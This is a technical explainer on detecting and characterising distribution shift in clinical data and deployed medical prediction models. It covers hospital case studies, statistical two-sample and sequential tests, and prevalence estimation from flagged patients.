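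An analyst can count every combination of values for two variables, but dozens of variables would have more combinations than there are patients. Analysts therefore usually compress the variables into two or three scores per patient, called components, and compare the distributions of these scores. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted combinations of variables on which patients differ most.

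### A hospital that moved

La Fe, a 1,000-bed hospital in Valencia, moved to new buildings between December 2010 and February 2011. In *Temporal variability analysis reveals biases in electronic health records* (2019), Pérez-Benito, Sáez and colleagues applied the method to the hospital's 108,347 admissions from 2010 to 2016. They first analyzed all the variables together, compressed into a single component, and then checked each variable separately to find which had changed.

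The move dominated the first map. December 2010 and January 2011 were 0.74 apart, and February and March 2011 were 0.73 apart. During the move, the hospital admitted fewer patients, who were older and had more urgent cases. It also changed its information system and combined the services of four centres into one. The distances therefore reflect changes in patients, care and record-keeping, which the map can't separate.

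Such a large break can hide smaller ones. The researchers removed everything before March 2011 and repeated the analysis. It showed that the destination of discharged patients changed in 2013, when the hospital began to send chronic patients back to the old buildings for follow-up, and again in 2016, when it closed that unit. The length of stay changed in early 2014, when the hospital began admitting patients on the morning of planned surgery instead of the night before. The share of operations done on the day of admission rose from 0% to 75%.

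The study shows that the method can detect changes that hospital managers recognise. It's weaker evidence that every break has a real cause, because the team looked for an explanation after seeing each break, and a large hospital makes so many changes in seven years that at least one usually falls near any given date.

### Comparing hospitals

On a map of hospitals, the questions are how much the hospitals differ overall and which ones stand out, since hospitals have no order in time and so show no trends or seasons. Sáez, Robles and García-Gómez (2014) proposed a measure for each question in *Stability metrics for multi-source biomedical data based on simplicial projections*.

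Both start from a map with one point for each hospital, but with as many dimensions as the distances require, up to one fewer than the number of hospitals. The centre of the map is the average position of the points. Let S be the number of hospitals and dₛ the distance of hospital s from the centre. Global probabilistic deviation (GPD) is the average of these distances, divided by its largest possible value:

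GPD = (average of dₛ) / √((S − 1)/(2S)).

It is 0 if all the hospitals have the same distribution and 1 if no two of them have any value in common. If every pair of hospitals is the same distance apart, the GPD equals that distance. Source probabilistic outlyingness (SPO) applies to a single hospital:

SPOₛ = dₛ / (1 − 1/S).

It reaches 1 when the other hospitals are all identical and this one has nothing in common with them.

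If three of four hospitals have identical data and the fourth has completely different data, the centre is 0.25 from each of the three and 0.75 from the fourth. The GPD is 0.61, and the fourth hospital has an SPO of 1. The other three each have an SPO of 0.33, even though their data are identical, because the fourth moves the centre towards itself. An SPO is therefore easiest to interpret next to those of the other hospitals.

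The paper tests both measures on a public heart disease dataset from Cleveland, Budapest, Zurich and Long Beach, which had 738 patients after the researchers removed incomplete records. Resting blood pressure was similar across the four hospitals, with a GPD of 0.12. Cholesterol differed more, with a GPD of 0.67, and the Swiss data had an SPO of 0.97, against 0.39 to 0.44 for the others. This was probably due to a coding error. The dataset codes missing values as −9, but the Swiss hospital appears to have entered 0, so many of its patients seemed to have no cholesterol. The SPO showed which hospital differed, but the researchers had to look at the values to find out why. A model trained on the combined data could have used the zeros as if they were real measurements from Swiss patients.

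### Splitting the data by outcome

Comparing inputs cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the marker example, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the marker results before and after the new treatment is 0.

If outcomes are available, an analyst can split each batch into patients who died and patients who survived, and compare P(X|Y) over time. Among those who died, 77% were positive before the treatment and 63% afterwards, a distance of 0.13. Since P(X) stayed the same, the change in P(X|Y) implies a concept shift.

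A change in P(X|Y) is not enough without that condition, because it also occurs under the covariate shift in the example, where the share of positives among the dead rises from 77% to 89%. In their study of MIMIC-IV, which compares IGT patterns with the performance of prediction models, Fernández-Narro and colleagues therefore used Bayes' theorem to calculate P(Y|X) for each variable and mapped that too.

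### Three case studies with dashi

In May 2026 Fernández-Narro and colleagues described dashi, a Python library that extends EHRtemporalVariability, and applied it to three datasets. The library adds tools to compare hospitals, compress many variables into a few components, and split data by outcome. A separate module trains simple prediction models on each batch and tests them on all the others, which shows whether a difference between batches affects performance.

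**Gestational diabetes.** The first dataset contains 96,000 simulated records of pregnant women at one hospital, in monthly batches from 2021 to 2024. The task is to identify women with gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, from blood glucose, body mass index, age and other measurements. The researchers designed the data so that staff often recorded the diagnosis late or wrongly in the first two years, and women with and without the label therefore had similar measurements. Recording improved during the third year and was consistent in the fourth.

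The fault is clearly visible in the heatmap for women with the diagnosis. In the early months, many of them have low fasting glucose, which makes little sense for diabetes. These low values disappear between late 2022 and early 2023, while the heatmap for women without the diagnosis is stable throughout. The IGT plot of the data split by outcome has two separate groups of months, and models trained on the early, badly coded years performed poorly on later ones. The concept shift is only in the labels, as with a new definition of sepsis. Since the researchers knew what they had hidden and where, this is more a demonstration than a test.

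**COVID-19 in Mexico.** The second dataset is a random sample of 4,000 patients a year from Mexico's public COVID-19 registry for 2020 to 2024. The task is to predict whether a patient tests positive. The batches are types of health-care institution rather than individual hospitals, and the registry identifies each type by number.

Types 1 and 15 lay far from the rest and had the highest SPO. Type 1 was also one of the smallest groups, and small batches tend to look more different than they are, so part of its distance may be noise. The frequency of the outcome also varied greatly. Nearly all the patients at institutions of types 15 and 99 had tested positive, whereas positive and negative results were balanced at type 4. When the researchers trained models, they left out institutions with very few patients or almost no variation in the outcome, so the results don't show how a model would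 have done at the most unusual institutions. Performance dropped between some of the remaining types, but models transferred well within certain groups of types.

**Emergency calls.** The third and largest dataset contains 2,574,230 emergency medical incidents in the Valencia region from 2014 to 2025. The task is to decide from the dispatcher's written notes whether a patient's life is in immediate danger. Since the method requires numbers, the researchers used BioLORD-2023, a language model for biomedical text, to turn each note into a representation (a list of numbers that captures its content). They then compressed these representations to three components.

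The largest change came at the end of 2014, when the emergency service changed its protocols and information storage system. On the IGT plot, the earliest calls are separate from those of later years, which drift gradually except for another marked shift in July 2021. The plot also separates warm months from cold ones, using only the wording of the notes. Splitting the calls by outcome added little, because life-threatening and other calls changed in much the same way.

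A smaller change appears in March 2020, and the researchers write that its source "is yet to be discovered". Spain's COVID-19 lockdown began that month and is an obvious candidate, but the researchers don't make that connection. The lockdown could have changed who called, what they called about or how dispatchers wrote their notes, and the map would look much the same in each case.

Models trained only on the earliest calls did worst on later years, as expected after such a large break. But every model did unusually well on the 2020 calls, whichever years it was trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the lockdown, which reduced the number and variety of injuries and routine emergencies and so made the remaining calls easier to classify. This is plausible, but the paper reports no test of it, such as checking whether performance also rises in other years on a similar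 mix of calls.

### Batch size, lost detail and the analyst's eye

The results depend on the size of the batches. *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time*, which applied the method to records of heart disease in two English databases, describes Jensen–Shannon distances as independent of sample size. This is true of the underlying distributions but not of estimates from small samples. Suppose two months have 1,000 patients each, all from the same population, with 100 equally common diagnoses. The counts will differ by chance, and the distance between the two months will be about 0.19, which is more than the 0.17 for a real rise in positive patients from 30% to 50%. With 100,000 patients a month, the distance due to chance falls to about 0.02. Sáez and colleagues note the same problem in the heart disease study, where the small number of patients pushed up the GPD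 for pairs of variables.

Larger batches reduce this noise, but they make it harder to date a change. In the US discharge data, averaging over a moving window of 12 months removed the seasonal pattern completely, which helps when looking for a slow trend but can blur a sudden break. In MIMIC-IV, which also disguises dates, the estimated year of an admission may be wrong by one year in either direction, so even yearly batches overlap.

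Smoothing can also remove real detail. The US age data have a thin gap, visible only without smoothing, that starts at about age 47 in 2000 and moves up one year of age each year, as it would if one generation were unusually small. Sáez and colleagues attribute the gap to low birth rates around 1943, during the Second World War, but people aged 47 in 2000 were born in about 1953, so either the age or the explanation must be wrong.

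Compressing many variables into three components discards far more. In the MIMIC-IV study, the three components retained only 15.16% of the variation between patients. They capture the ways in which patients differ most, but a shift may affect something else. A change in one rarely used drug, for example, could easily be lost in the discarded 85%. Fernández-Narro and colleagues stop at three components because people can't read a plot with more dimensions, and because distributions become much harder to estimate as dimensions are added. As a check, they repeated the MIMIC-IV analysis with a different compression method. Checking each variable separately, as at La Fe, is another safeguard, although it misses changes that affect only combinations of variables.

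The analyst has to look at the map and decide what counts as a gap, because neither GPD nor SPO comes with a threshold above which hospitals are too different to combine. Clustering software can group the points automatically, but the analyst still chooses how close two points must be to belong together. The 2014 paper proposes a more formal rule, which tracks each month's distance from a reference month and issues a warning, and then an alarm, when the distances rise above their earlier range. For the US age data, it gave a warning in month 46, during the slow trend, and an alarm at the 2008 recoding. The dashi library has no automatic alarm, and its developers plan to study more datasets before they set thresholds. Formal statistical tests can assess whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

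Interpreting a change also requires knowledge from outside the data. At La Fe, the analysts first treated the changes of early 2014 and early 2015 as separate. The hospital's experts recognised them as parts of one plan. La Fe had changed its admission rules for surgery to free up beds before taking on some 80,000 people from another hospital's area.

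## How do statistical tests tell a shift in incoming data from chance?

Chance alone can produce a larger Jensen–Shannon distance than a real shift, as in the example of 100 equally common diagnoses. A statistical test accounts for this by estimating how large a distance chance would produce in samples of a given size.

Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. The reference data come from a distribution P and the incoming data from a distribution Q, and the null hypothesis is that P = Q. The analyst calculates a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a value at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below the significance level, usually 5%, the result counts as a detected shift. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

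The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift. Power depends on the size of the shift and the number of records, so a test that finds no shift has not shown that P = Q, because there may be too few records to detect one.

### The permutation test

If both samples come from the same distribution, chance alone determines which records are in which sample. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use this to turn any measure of difference into a test. The analyst calculates the measure for the real samples, then pools all the records, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the measure again. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the real one.

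When the share of positive markers rises from 30% to 50%, with 1,000 patients a month, the observed Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.17. Most shuffles give a distance below 0.02, and only about 5% give one above 0.04, so the observed distance is far outside the range expected by chance. For the 100 diagnoses, shuffling alone gives distances around 0.19, so an observed distance of 0.19 is no evidence of a shift.

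The permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it requires independent records. A patient admitted five times contributes five similar records, and an ordinary shuffle would scatter them across both groups. Shuffling by patient instead of by admission keeps them together.

### Testing one variable at a time

For a numerical variable such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F₀(x) be the share of reference patients with a value of x or less, and F₁(x) the same share for incoming patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

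D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|.

If 40% of reference patients and 45% of incoming patients are aged 60 or under, and the curves are no further apart at any other age, D is 0.05. With n₀ reference and n₁ incoming records, the test detects a shift at the 5% level if D is greater than

1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁)).

With 200 records on each side, this threshold is 0.136, so the test misses the gap of 0.05. With 2,000 on each side, it is 0.043, so the same gap counts as a shift. But if the 2,000 records are four nearly identical images from each of 500 patients, the threshold should be about 0.086, and an analyst who uses 0.043 will get too many false alarms.

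The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is poor at detecting shifts at the extremes of a distribution. If the share of patients with a dangerously high lactate level rises from 1% to 3%, the cumulative distribution curves that the test compares differ by only 0.02 at that threshold. When shifts in rare events matter, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes.

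For a coded variable, the chi-squared test compares the observed count O in each category with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

In the marker example, 300 of 1,000 reference patients and 500 of 1,000 incoming patients are positive. Equal proportions would give 400 positives and 600 negatives in each sample, so every count is off by 100, and X² = 2 × 100²/400 + 2 × 100²/600 ≈ 83. This is above 3.84, the 5% threshold for a variable with two categories. If each sample had only 20 patients, with 6 positive in the reference sample and 10 in the incoming one, X² would be 1.7, and the test would not detect the same change in proportions.

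### Many variables, many false alarms

A hospital record contains hundreds of variables. If an analyst tests 100 independent variables at the 5% level and none has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Variables in real records are correlated, which lowers this probability, but false alarms remain likely.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 variables, each test uses a level of 0.05%, which keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the variables are correlated. The correction also lowers each test's power. With 2,000 records on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises from 0.043 to 0.064, so the test misses the gap of 0.05 again. A permutation test also needs more shuffles, because 1,000 can't measure a p-value as small as 0.0005.

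A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of detected shifts that are false. Dolin and colleagues suggest versions that still work when a hospital keeps adding tests. The approach suits a team that can investigate ten alarms and accept that one of them may be false.

### Testing all the variables together

The artificial relabelling of men and women in the US discharge data changed only the relationship between age and sex, so separate tests of each variable would have missed it. Two kinds of test use whole records instead of single variables.

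The first uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If two samples come from the same distribution, a reference record and an incoming record should be as similar, on average, as two records from the same sample. A function called a kernel, k, measures the similarity. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they become more different. The scale σ determines how quickly it falls, and analysts often set it to the median distance between records. With x and x′ standing for two different reference records, and y and y′ for two different incoming ones,

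MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

In the marker example, with positive coded as 1, negative as 0 and σ = 1, two patients with the same result have a similarity of 1, and two with different results have a similarity of 0.37. The average similarity is 0.735 within the reference data (30% positive), 0.684 within the incoming data (50% positive) and 0.684 between the two, so MMD² = 0.735 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.684 ≈ 0.051. A permutation test then shows whether this value is larger than chance would produce.

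With a suitable kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so in principle it can detect any change in the records, though a test with a badly chosen kernel may need an enormous sample to do so. The analyst must choose the kernel without looking at the test data, since picking the one that gives the largest difference would create false alarms.

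The second method trains a classifier to tell reference records from incoming ones. The analyst labels the records "old" and "new", trains the classifier on part of each sample and tests it on the rest. If P = Q, the classifier can do no better than guessing. On a balanced test set of 100 records, it would need to get at least 59 right for a significant result at the 5% level. With 1,000 records, 527 would be enough. The analyst needs a separate test set because a flexible classifier can memorise its training records even when P = Q.

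The classifier can also help show what has changed, because the analyst can look at the records it most confidently labels as new. But it will use any difference, however unimportant. In the MIMIC-III intensive-care records, it could separate the years before and after the 2008 software change by the heart-rate codes alone, and this might hide a change in the patients.

### Reducing images and long records

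Analysts usually reduce each image or long record to a short representation before testing for a shift, because the raw data have so many dimensions. A colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, for example, contains 786,432 numbers. Testing each number separately would require a tiny significance level for each test, and a single pixel carries little information about the picture. Kernel tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

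In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared combinations of representation and test, and later studies have adopted their approach. The three researchers created shifts of known type and strength in two public image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. For some shifts they rotated the images or added noise, and for others they removed images of one category, which is a prior shift. They then recorded how often each combination detected the shift at the 5% level, using between 10 and 10,000 incoming images.

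One of the representations was the list of probabilities that a model trained to classify the images gave for each category. Another came from an untrained autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers, here with random settings. The table shows the share of shifts detected, averaged over all types of shift. The researchers ran the MMD tests on no more than 1,000 images because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of images.

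| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Model outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier of old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on model outputs, with a Bonferroni correction, did best overall. A hospital that uses a model already has these outputs, so it needs no extra network to run the test. But the detection rate varied widely with the size and type of shift. With 100 images, the test detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. It also did poorly when one category was removed, detecting the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

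Any reduction can hide a shift. Many different images give the same output, so the images can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone designs the shift to escape detection. That seems less safe to assume in medicine, because a model for one disease may learn to ignore much of what is in an image.

### Detecting shifts in retinal photographs

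In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested similar methods on photographs of the retina. The company EyePACS supplied 186,266 images of 44,135 patients from several hospitals in California, and they used the 130,486 images (31,805 patients) with adequate quality and complete information. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The model's sensitivity for cases that need referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could alter its overall performance.

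The reference data were a mixture of all the usable images. For each simulated shift, the incoming data came from one group only, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. Koch and colleagues compared three tests at the 5% level:

- a classifier trained to tell reference images from incoming ones, with the difference between its average scores for the two samples as the test statistic
- an MMD test whose kernel included a neural network, trained to make the MMD as large as possible on separate images
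- Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the retinopathy model's five output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction.

The table gives detection rates for the first two tests after training on 1,000 images from each side.

| Incoming images | Test | 50 test images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | Classifier | 72% | 84% | 93% |
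| | MMD | 34% | 35% | 100% |
| Only the lowest usable image quality | Classifier | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Only women | Classifier | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 18% |

A detection rate near 5% means the test did no better than raising false alarms at random. The classifier's rate was that low when the incoming images were all from women. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which human experts can't, but the classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. A clinic that photographs 100 patients a week, with four images each, would take about a year and a half to collect that many.

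The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests matched the classifier for patients with other eye diseases, with perfect detection from as few as 100 test images. They did worse than the classifier on most other shifts, and they can only detect shifts that change the model's predictions. All three methods easily detected images of too poor quality to interpret, which the reference data did not contain. The classifier and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests needed about 50 test images for this, and the MMD test needed about 200.

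Shifts toward a single ethnic group were easier to detect when that group was rare in the reference data. When the incoming images came only from Latin American patients, who made up the majority of the reference data, the classifier needed 2,000 training images to approach perfect detection, and the other two tests failed to detect the shift.

Koch and colleagues favour the classifier, but it did badly on small samples in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. Training images, which the table leaves out, explain part of the difference. The classifier and the MMD test were each first trained on 1,000 incoming images, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests needed none. The classifier's design also matters. When Koch and colleagues replaced its 50-layer network with a shallow one, its detection rate for low-quality images fell from 100% to 18%, even with 500 test images. A hospital that wants an answer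 within days may therefore do better testing the model's outputs, while a classifier may suit a manufacturer with a large stock of recent images.

The simulated shifts were also much larger than most real ones. Patients with other eye diseases supplied 10% of the reference images and 100% of the incoming ones, and the share of women rose from 60% to 100%. In another experiment, the researchers only made low-quality images more common, and all three tests detected less, although the classifier did best. The high detection rates in the table therefore don't show how well the tests would detect a gradual change in a clinic's patients.

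### Testing a stream of data

Monitoring a hospital over time means testing repeatedly. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any ordinary test will give a false alarm if it is repeated for long enough on a stable data stream. If the weeks are independent, a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Two measures are therefore useful for a continuous monitor. The average run length is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. The weekly test has an average run length of 20 weeks. A stricter threshold lengthens both the average run length and the detection delay.

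Control charts, which come from factory quality control, are the oldest method of this kind. A Shewhart chart gives an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. Suppose a hospital tests 100 patients a week for the marker and 30% are normally positive. The standard deviation of the weekly share is 4.6 percentage points, so the limits are about 16% and 44%. If the true share rises to 35% and stays there, the weekly share will exceed the upper limit only about once every six months.

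A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the deviations. For week t, with value xₜ and usual mean μ,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

The sum starts at 0, and the chart gives an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often half the smallest change of interest, keeps ordinary variation from building up. With k = 2.5 points and h = 18, a share of exactly 35% every week would add 2.5 points a week and cause an alarm in the eighth week. A second sum detects decreases. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart works similarly but tracks an average that gives recent weeks more weight, which suits slow changes.

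Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, developed a CUSUM that detects outbreaks from a model's predictions, without any labels. It assumes a prior shift, in which the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Let π be the usual share of patients with the disease, π′ the share during an outbreak, and A(x) the model's predicted probability for a patient. Each patient then multiplies the evidence for an outbreak by

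(π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)) × A(x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

They applied it to dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, using records of 5,720 children and teenagers with fever at three Vietnamese hospitals. About 30% had dengue, and the researchers simulated a sudden rise to 68%. With these figures, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% multiplies the evidence for a rise by about 1.9, one with a risk of 10% multiplies it by 0.64, and one with a risk of 30% leaves it unchanged. As in the ordinary CUSUM, the running total can't fall far enough to cancel out later evidence.

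The method detected the outbreak after about 26 patients, with an average of 500 patients between false alarms. Knowing each patient's true dengue status would have cut the delay to about 12 patients. Doubling the average interval between false alarms to 1,000 patients increased the delay only from about 26 patients to about 31.

The monitor is fast because it assumes that the frequency of the disease changes but its symptoms do not. In separate simulations with artificial data, both changed. In the worst case, patients without the disease came to look sicker than those with it, and the monitor took an average of 541 patients to detect the shift. That made it useless, since the average time to a false alarm was about 500 patients. A more general method that assumed nothing about the type of shift took an average of 177 patients.

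Control charts can also track performance within groups of patients. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for checking clinical risk models for unfairness, applies a CUSUM chart to a fairness measure for each group. The paper calls this a first attempt, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

### Guarantees that hold at any time

Even with a long average run length, a monitor will eventually give a false alarm. Newer methods limit the probability of ever giving one, no matter how long monitoring lasts or when someone decides to stop. They treat testing as a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

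*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to monitor prediction models. For each new patient, the basic method calculates the model's error, such as the difference between the predicted and actual value, and ranks it among the errors for earlier patients. The p-value is the share of errors at least as large. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A harmful shift makes the errors larger and the p-values smaller.

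An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each p-value before seeing it. The bet multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. If a shift brings a run of p-values of 0.1, each bet on small values multiplies the money by 1.4, and the alarm comes after 14 patients.

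The basic method raises an alarm for any change in the distribution of errors, even a harmless one. WATCH adds a second monitor that checks only the inputs. When this monitor detects a covariate shift, WATCH reweights the earlier patients to resemble the new ones, and the main monitor raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual. Prinster and colleagues tested this on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health-care use and spending, with a covariate shift that did not make the predictions less reliable. WATCH avoided the needless alarms that the basic method raised.

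The researchers also simulated harmful concept shifts in three datasets. With a 1% limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm, WATCH detected the shift in the expenditure survey after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracked the model's error rate directly. WATCH was also more than three times as fast as the earlier method in the other two datasets, on bicycle hire and superconducting materials. The reweighting in WATCH prevents needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection, since the basic betting method was just as fast.

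None of these datasets came from a hospital's live records. The method also needs the true outcome for every patient, so for a model that predicts death within 30 days, an alarm would come at least a month after the shift began. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and early versions of the paper left one out, although the correction did not affect the experiments.

Later work applies the same idea to other targets. Farran's PITMonitor checks calibration, but takes much longer than the best alternatives to detect changes that affect only some kinds of case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average error has risen too far above its original level. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), which is about generative AI, addresses how to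 choose what to monitor before anyone knows what will change. Betting methods let a team change its strategy as data accumulate, as long as it places each bet before seeing the result.

### Should such testing be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals and manufacturers should routinely test predictive models in this way. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They write that existing checks are often manual and sporadic, and that clinicians may notice a problem only after it has harmed patients. A formal test has a stated error rate, and someone else can repeat it.

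They propose testing for a change in the data and, if there is one, then testing for a drop in performance. They prefer this to continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself, because frequent updates require many labels and make it hard to tell which version made a given prediction. They also reject betting methods such as the one behind WATCH as a foundation, partly because these usually assume that patients are interchangeable over time. Changes in treatment and differences between sites can violate that assumption. The objection has some merit, but the two-sample tests they recommend also assume that records within each period are independent.

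The 9% figure is good evidence that planned monitoring is rare, but it doesn't show that hypothesis tests would protect patients better than the alternatives. Dolin and colleagues compare the methods by their theoretical properties, not by results in hospitals. Their performance tests also need labels, and they describe the shortage of labels as an open problem.

A more basic objection is that with enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. With 200,000 records on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to 0.004, so a change of half a percentage point in the share of patients under 60 would count as a shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a real case in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its standard training and test sets are supposed to be random samples of the same data, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value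 was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below even the Bonferroni threshold, but the difference did not reduce the model's accuracy.

The objection applies to using the p-value alone, because a p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. Reporting D or the Jensen–Shannon distance alongside it shows the size of the difference separately. An analyst can also choose the sample size in advance so that the test is likely to detect a change large enough to matter and unlikely to flag smaller ones.

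To test for a drop in performance, Dolin and colleagues build a tolerance into the null hypothesis, so that the test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, τ, rather than whether it has changed at all. If accuracy drops from 90% to 89% with 100,000 patients in each period, an ordinary test finds a highly significant change, but a test with a tolerance of five points gives no alarm, however many patients it includes. The value of τ depends on how much harm the extra errors would do, so statistics can't determine it.

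## How can the type of a shift be identified?

A statistical test can show that incoming data differ from the reference data, but the right response depends on how they differ. If a disease has become more common, a hospital can usually correct a model by adjusting its output probabilities. If a new scanner has changed the images, the hospital has to process the new images to look like the old ones or train the model further. If both have happened, neither remedy is enough on its own.

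Correcting for the wrong type of shift can make a model's calibration worse. Roschewitz and colleagues showed this with a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish collection. When they raised the share of images with pneumonia from 3% to 20%, a standard correction for prior shift restored the model's calibration. When they instead changed only the mix of scanners, raising one machine's share of the images from 40% to 90%, the same correction made calibration much worse. It also failed when both changes occurred together.

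### Estimating prevalence from flagged patients

An invented example shows how one alarm can have two explanations. A model flags patients who may have a disease, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag) of 0.9. If 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model flags 80 of the 100 with it and 90 of the 900 without it. It therefore flags 17% of all patients, and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) is 47%.

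Some months later the model flags 24% of patients, and no labels have arrived yet. Let F be the share flagged, π the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then

F = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π),

which gives

π = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. Here it gives a prevalence of 0.14/0.7, or 20%. If the shift is a prior shift, prevalence has doubled and the positive predictive value has risen to 67%.

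The estimate is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, a condition that *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026) also states. A new scanner could change either one. Suppose prevalence is still 10% and sensitivity still 0.8, but the new images raise the false-positive rate from 10% to about 18%. The model again flags 24% of patients, but now only a third of them have the disease.

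| Per 1,000 patients | Original | Prior shift | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| All flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 67% | 33% |

The standard correction for prior shift multiplies the probability of each outcome by the change in how common that outcome is, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a flagged patient with a predicted risk of 47%, this gives

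(2 × 0.47) / (2 × 0.47 + 0.89 × 0.53) ≈ 67%.

That is correct if prevalence has doubled. If the scanner is responsible, the true risk is 33%, and the correction turns a moderate overestimate into an estimate twice the true figure. The PadChest model's calibration worsened for a similar reason.

Even after a genuine prior shift, adjusting the probabilities may not be enough. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, recommends also revisiting the rule that turns a score into a decision and the way developers assess performance.

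### Evidence that separates the two explanations

If both the prevalence and the false-positive rate may have changed, the share of flagged patients is not enough to determine them, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. The most direct additional evidence is a small number of labels. If doctors check the diagnosis in 50 flagged patients, they should find about 33 with the disease after a prior shift and about 17 after the change of scanner.

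If the old scanner is still in use, the hospital can compare the two machines. A prior shift raises the share of flagged patients on both, while a fault in the new scanner raises it only on that scanner. This works only if the hospital does not send sicker patients to one of the machines.

The scores may also help. Suppose that 40% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it get a very high score. Originally, 4.9% of all patients got such a score. If prevalence doubles, this share rises to 8.8%, but if the new scanner only pushes healthy patients slightly over the threshold, it stays at 4.9%. However, the scores could not distinguish a prior shift from a scanner that raised healthy patients' scores in just the right proportions.

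Finally, images of healthy patients can help distinguish a prior shift from a change of scanner, because only the change of scanner alters how those images look.

Sampling error makes the prevalence estimate uncertain. With 500 incoming patients, the 95% margin of error for the flagged share is about 3.7 percentage points. The estimator divides by 0.7, which widens the margin to 5.3 points, so the estimated prevalence could be from about 15% to 25%. The closer a model is to random guessing, the smaller the divisor and the wider the margin.

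### Identifying shifts in medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues' method combines evidence from scores and images and needs no labels for the incoming data. The 2025 conference version of their paper corrects the preprint's definition of prevalence shift.

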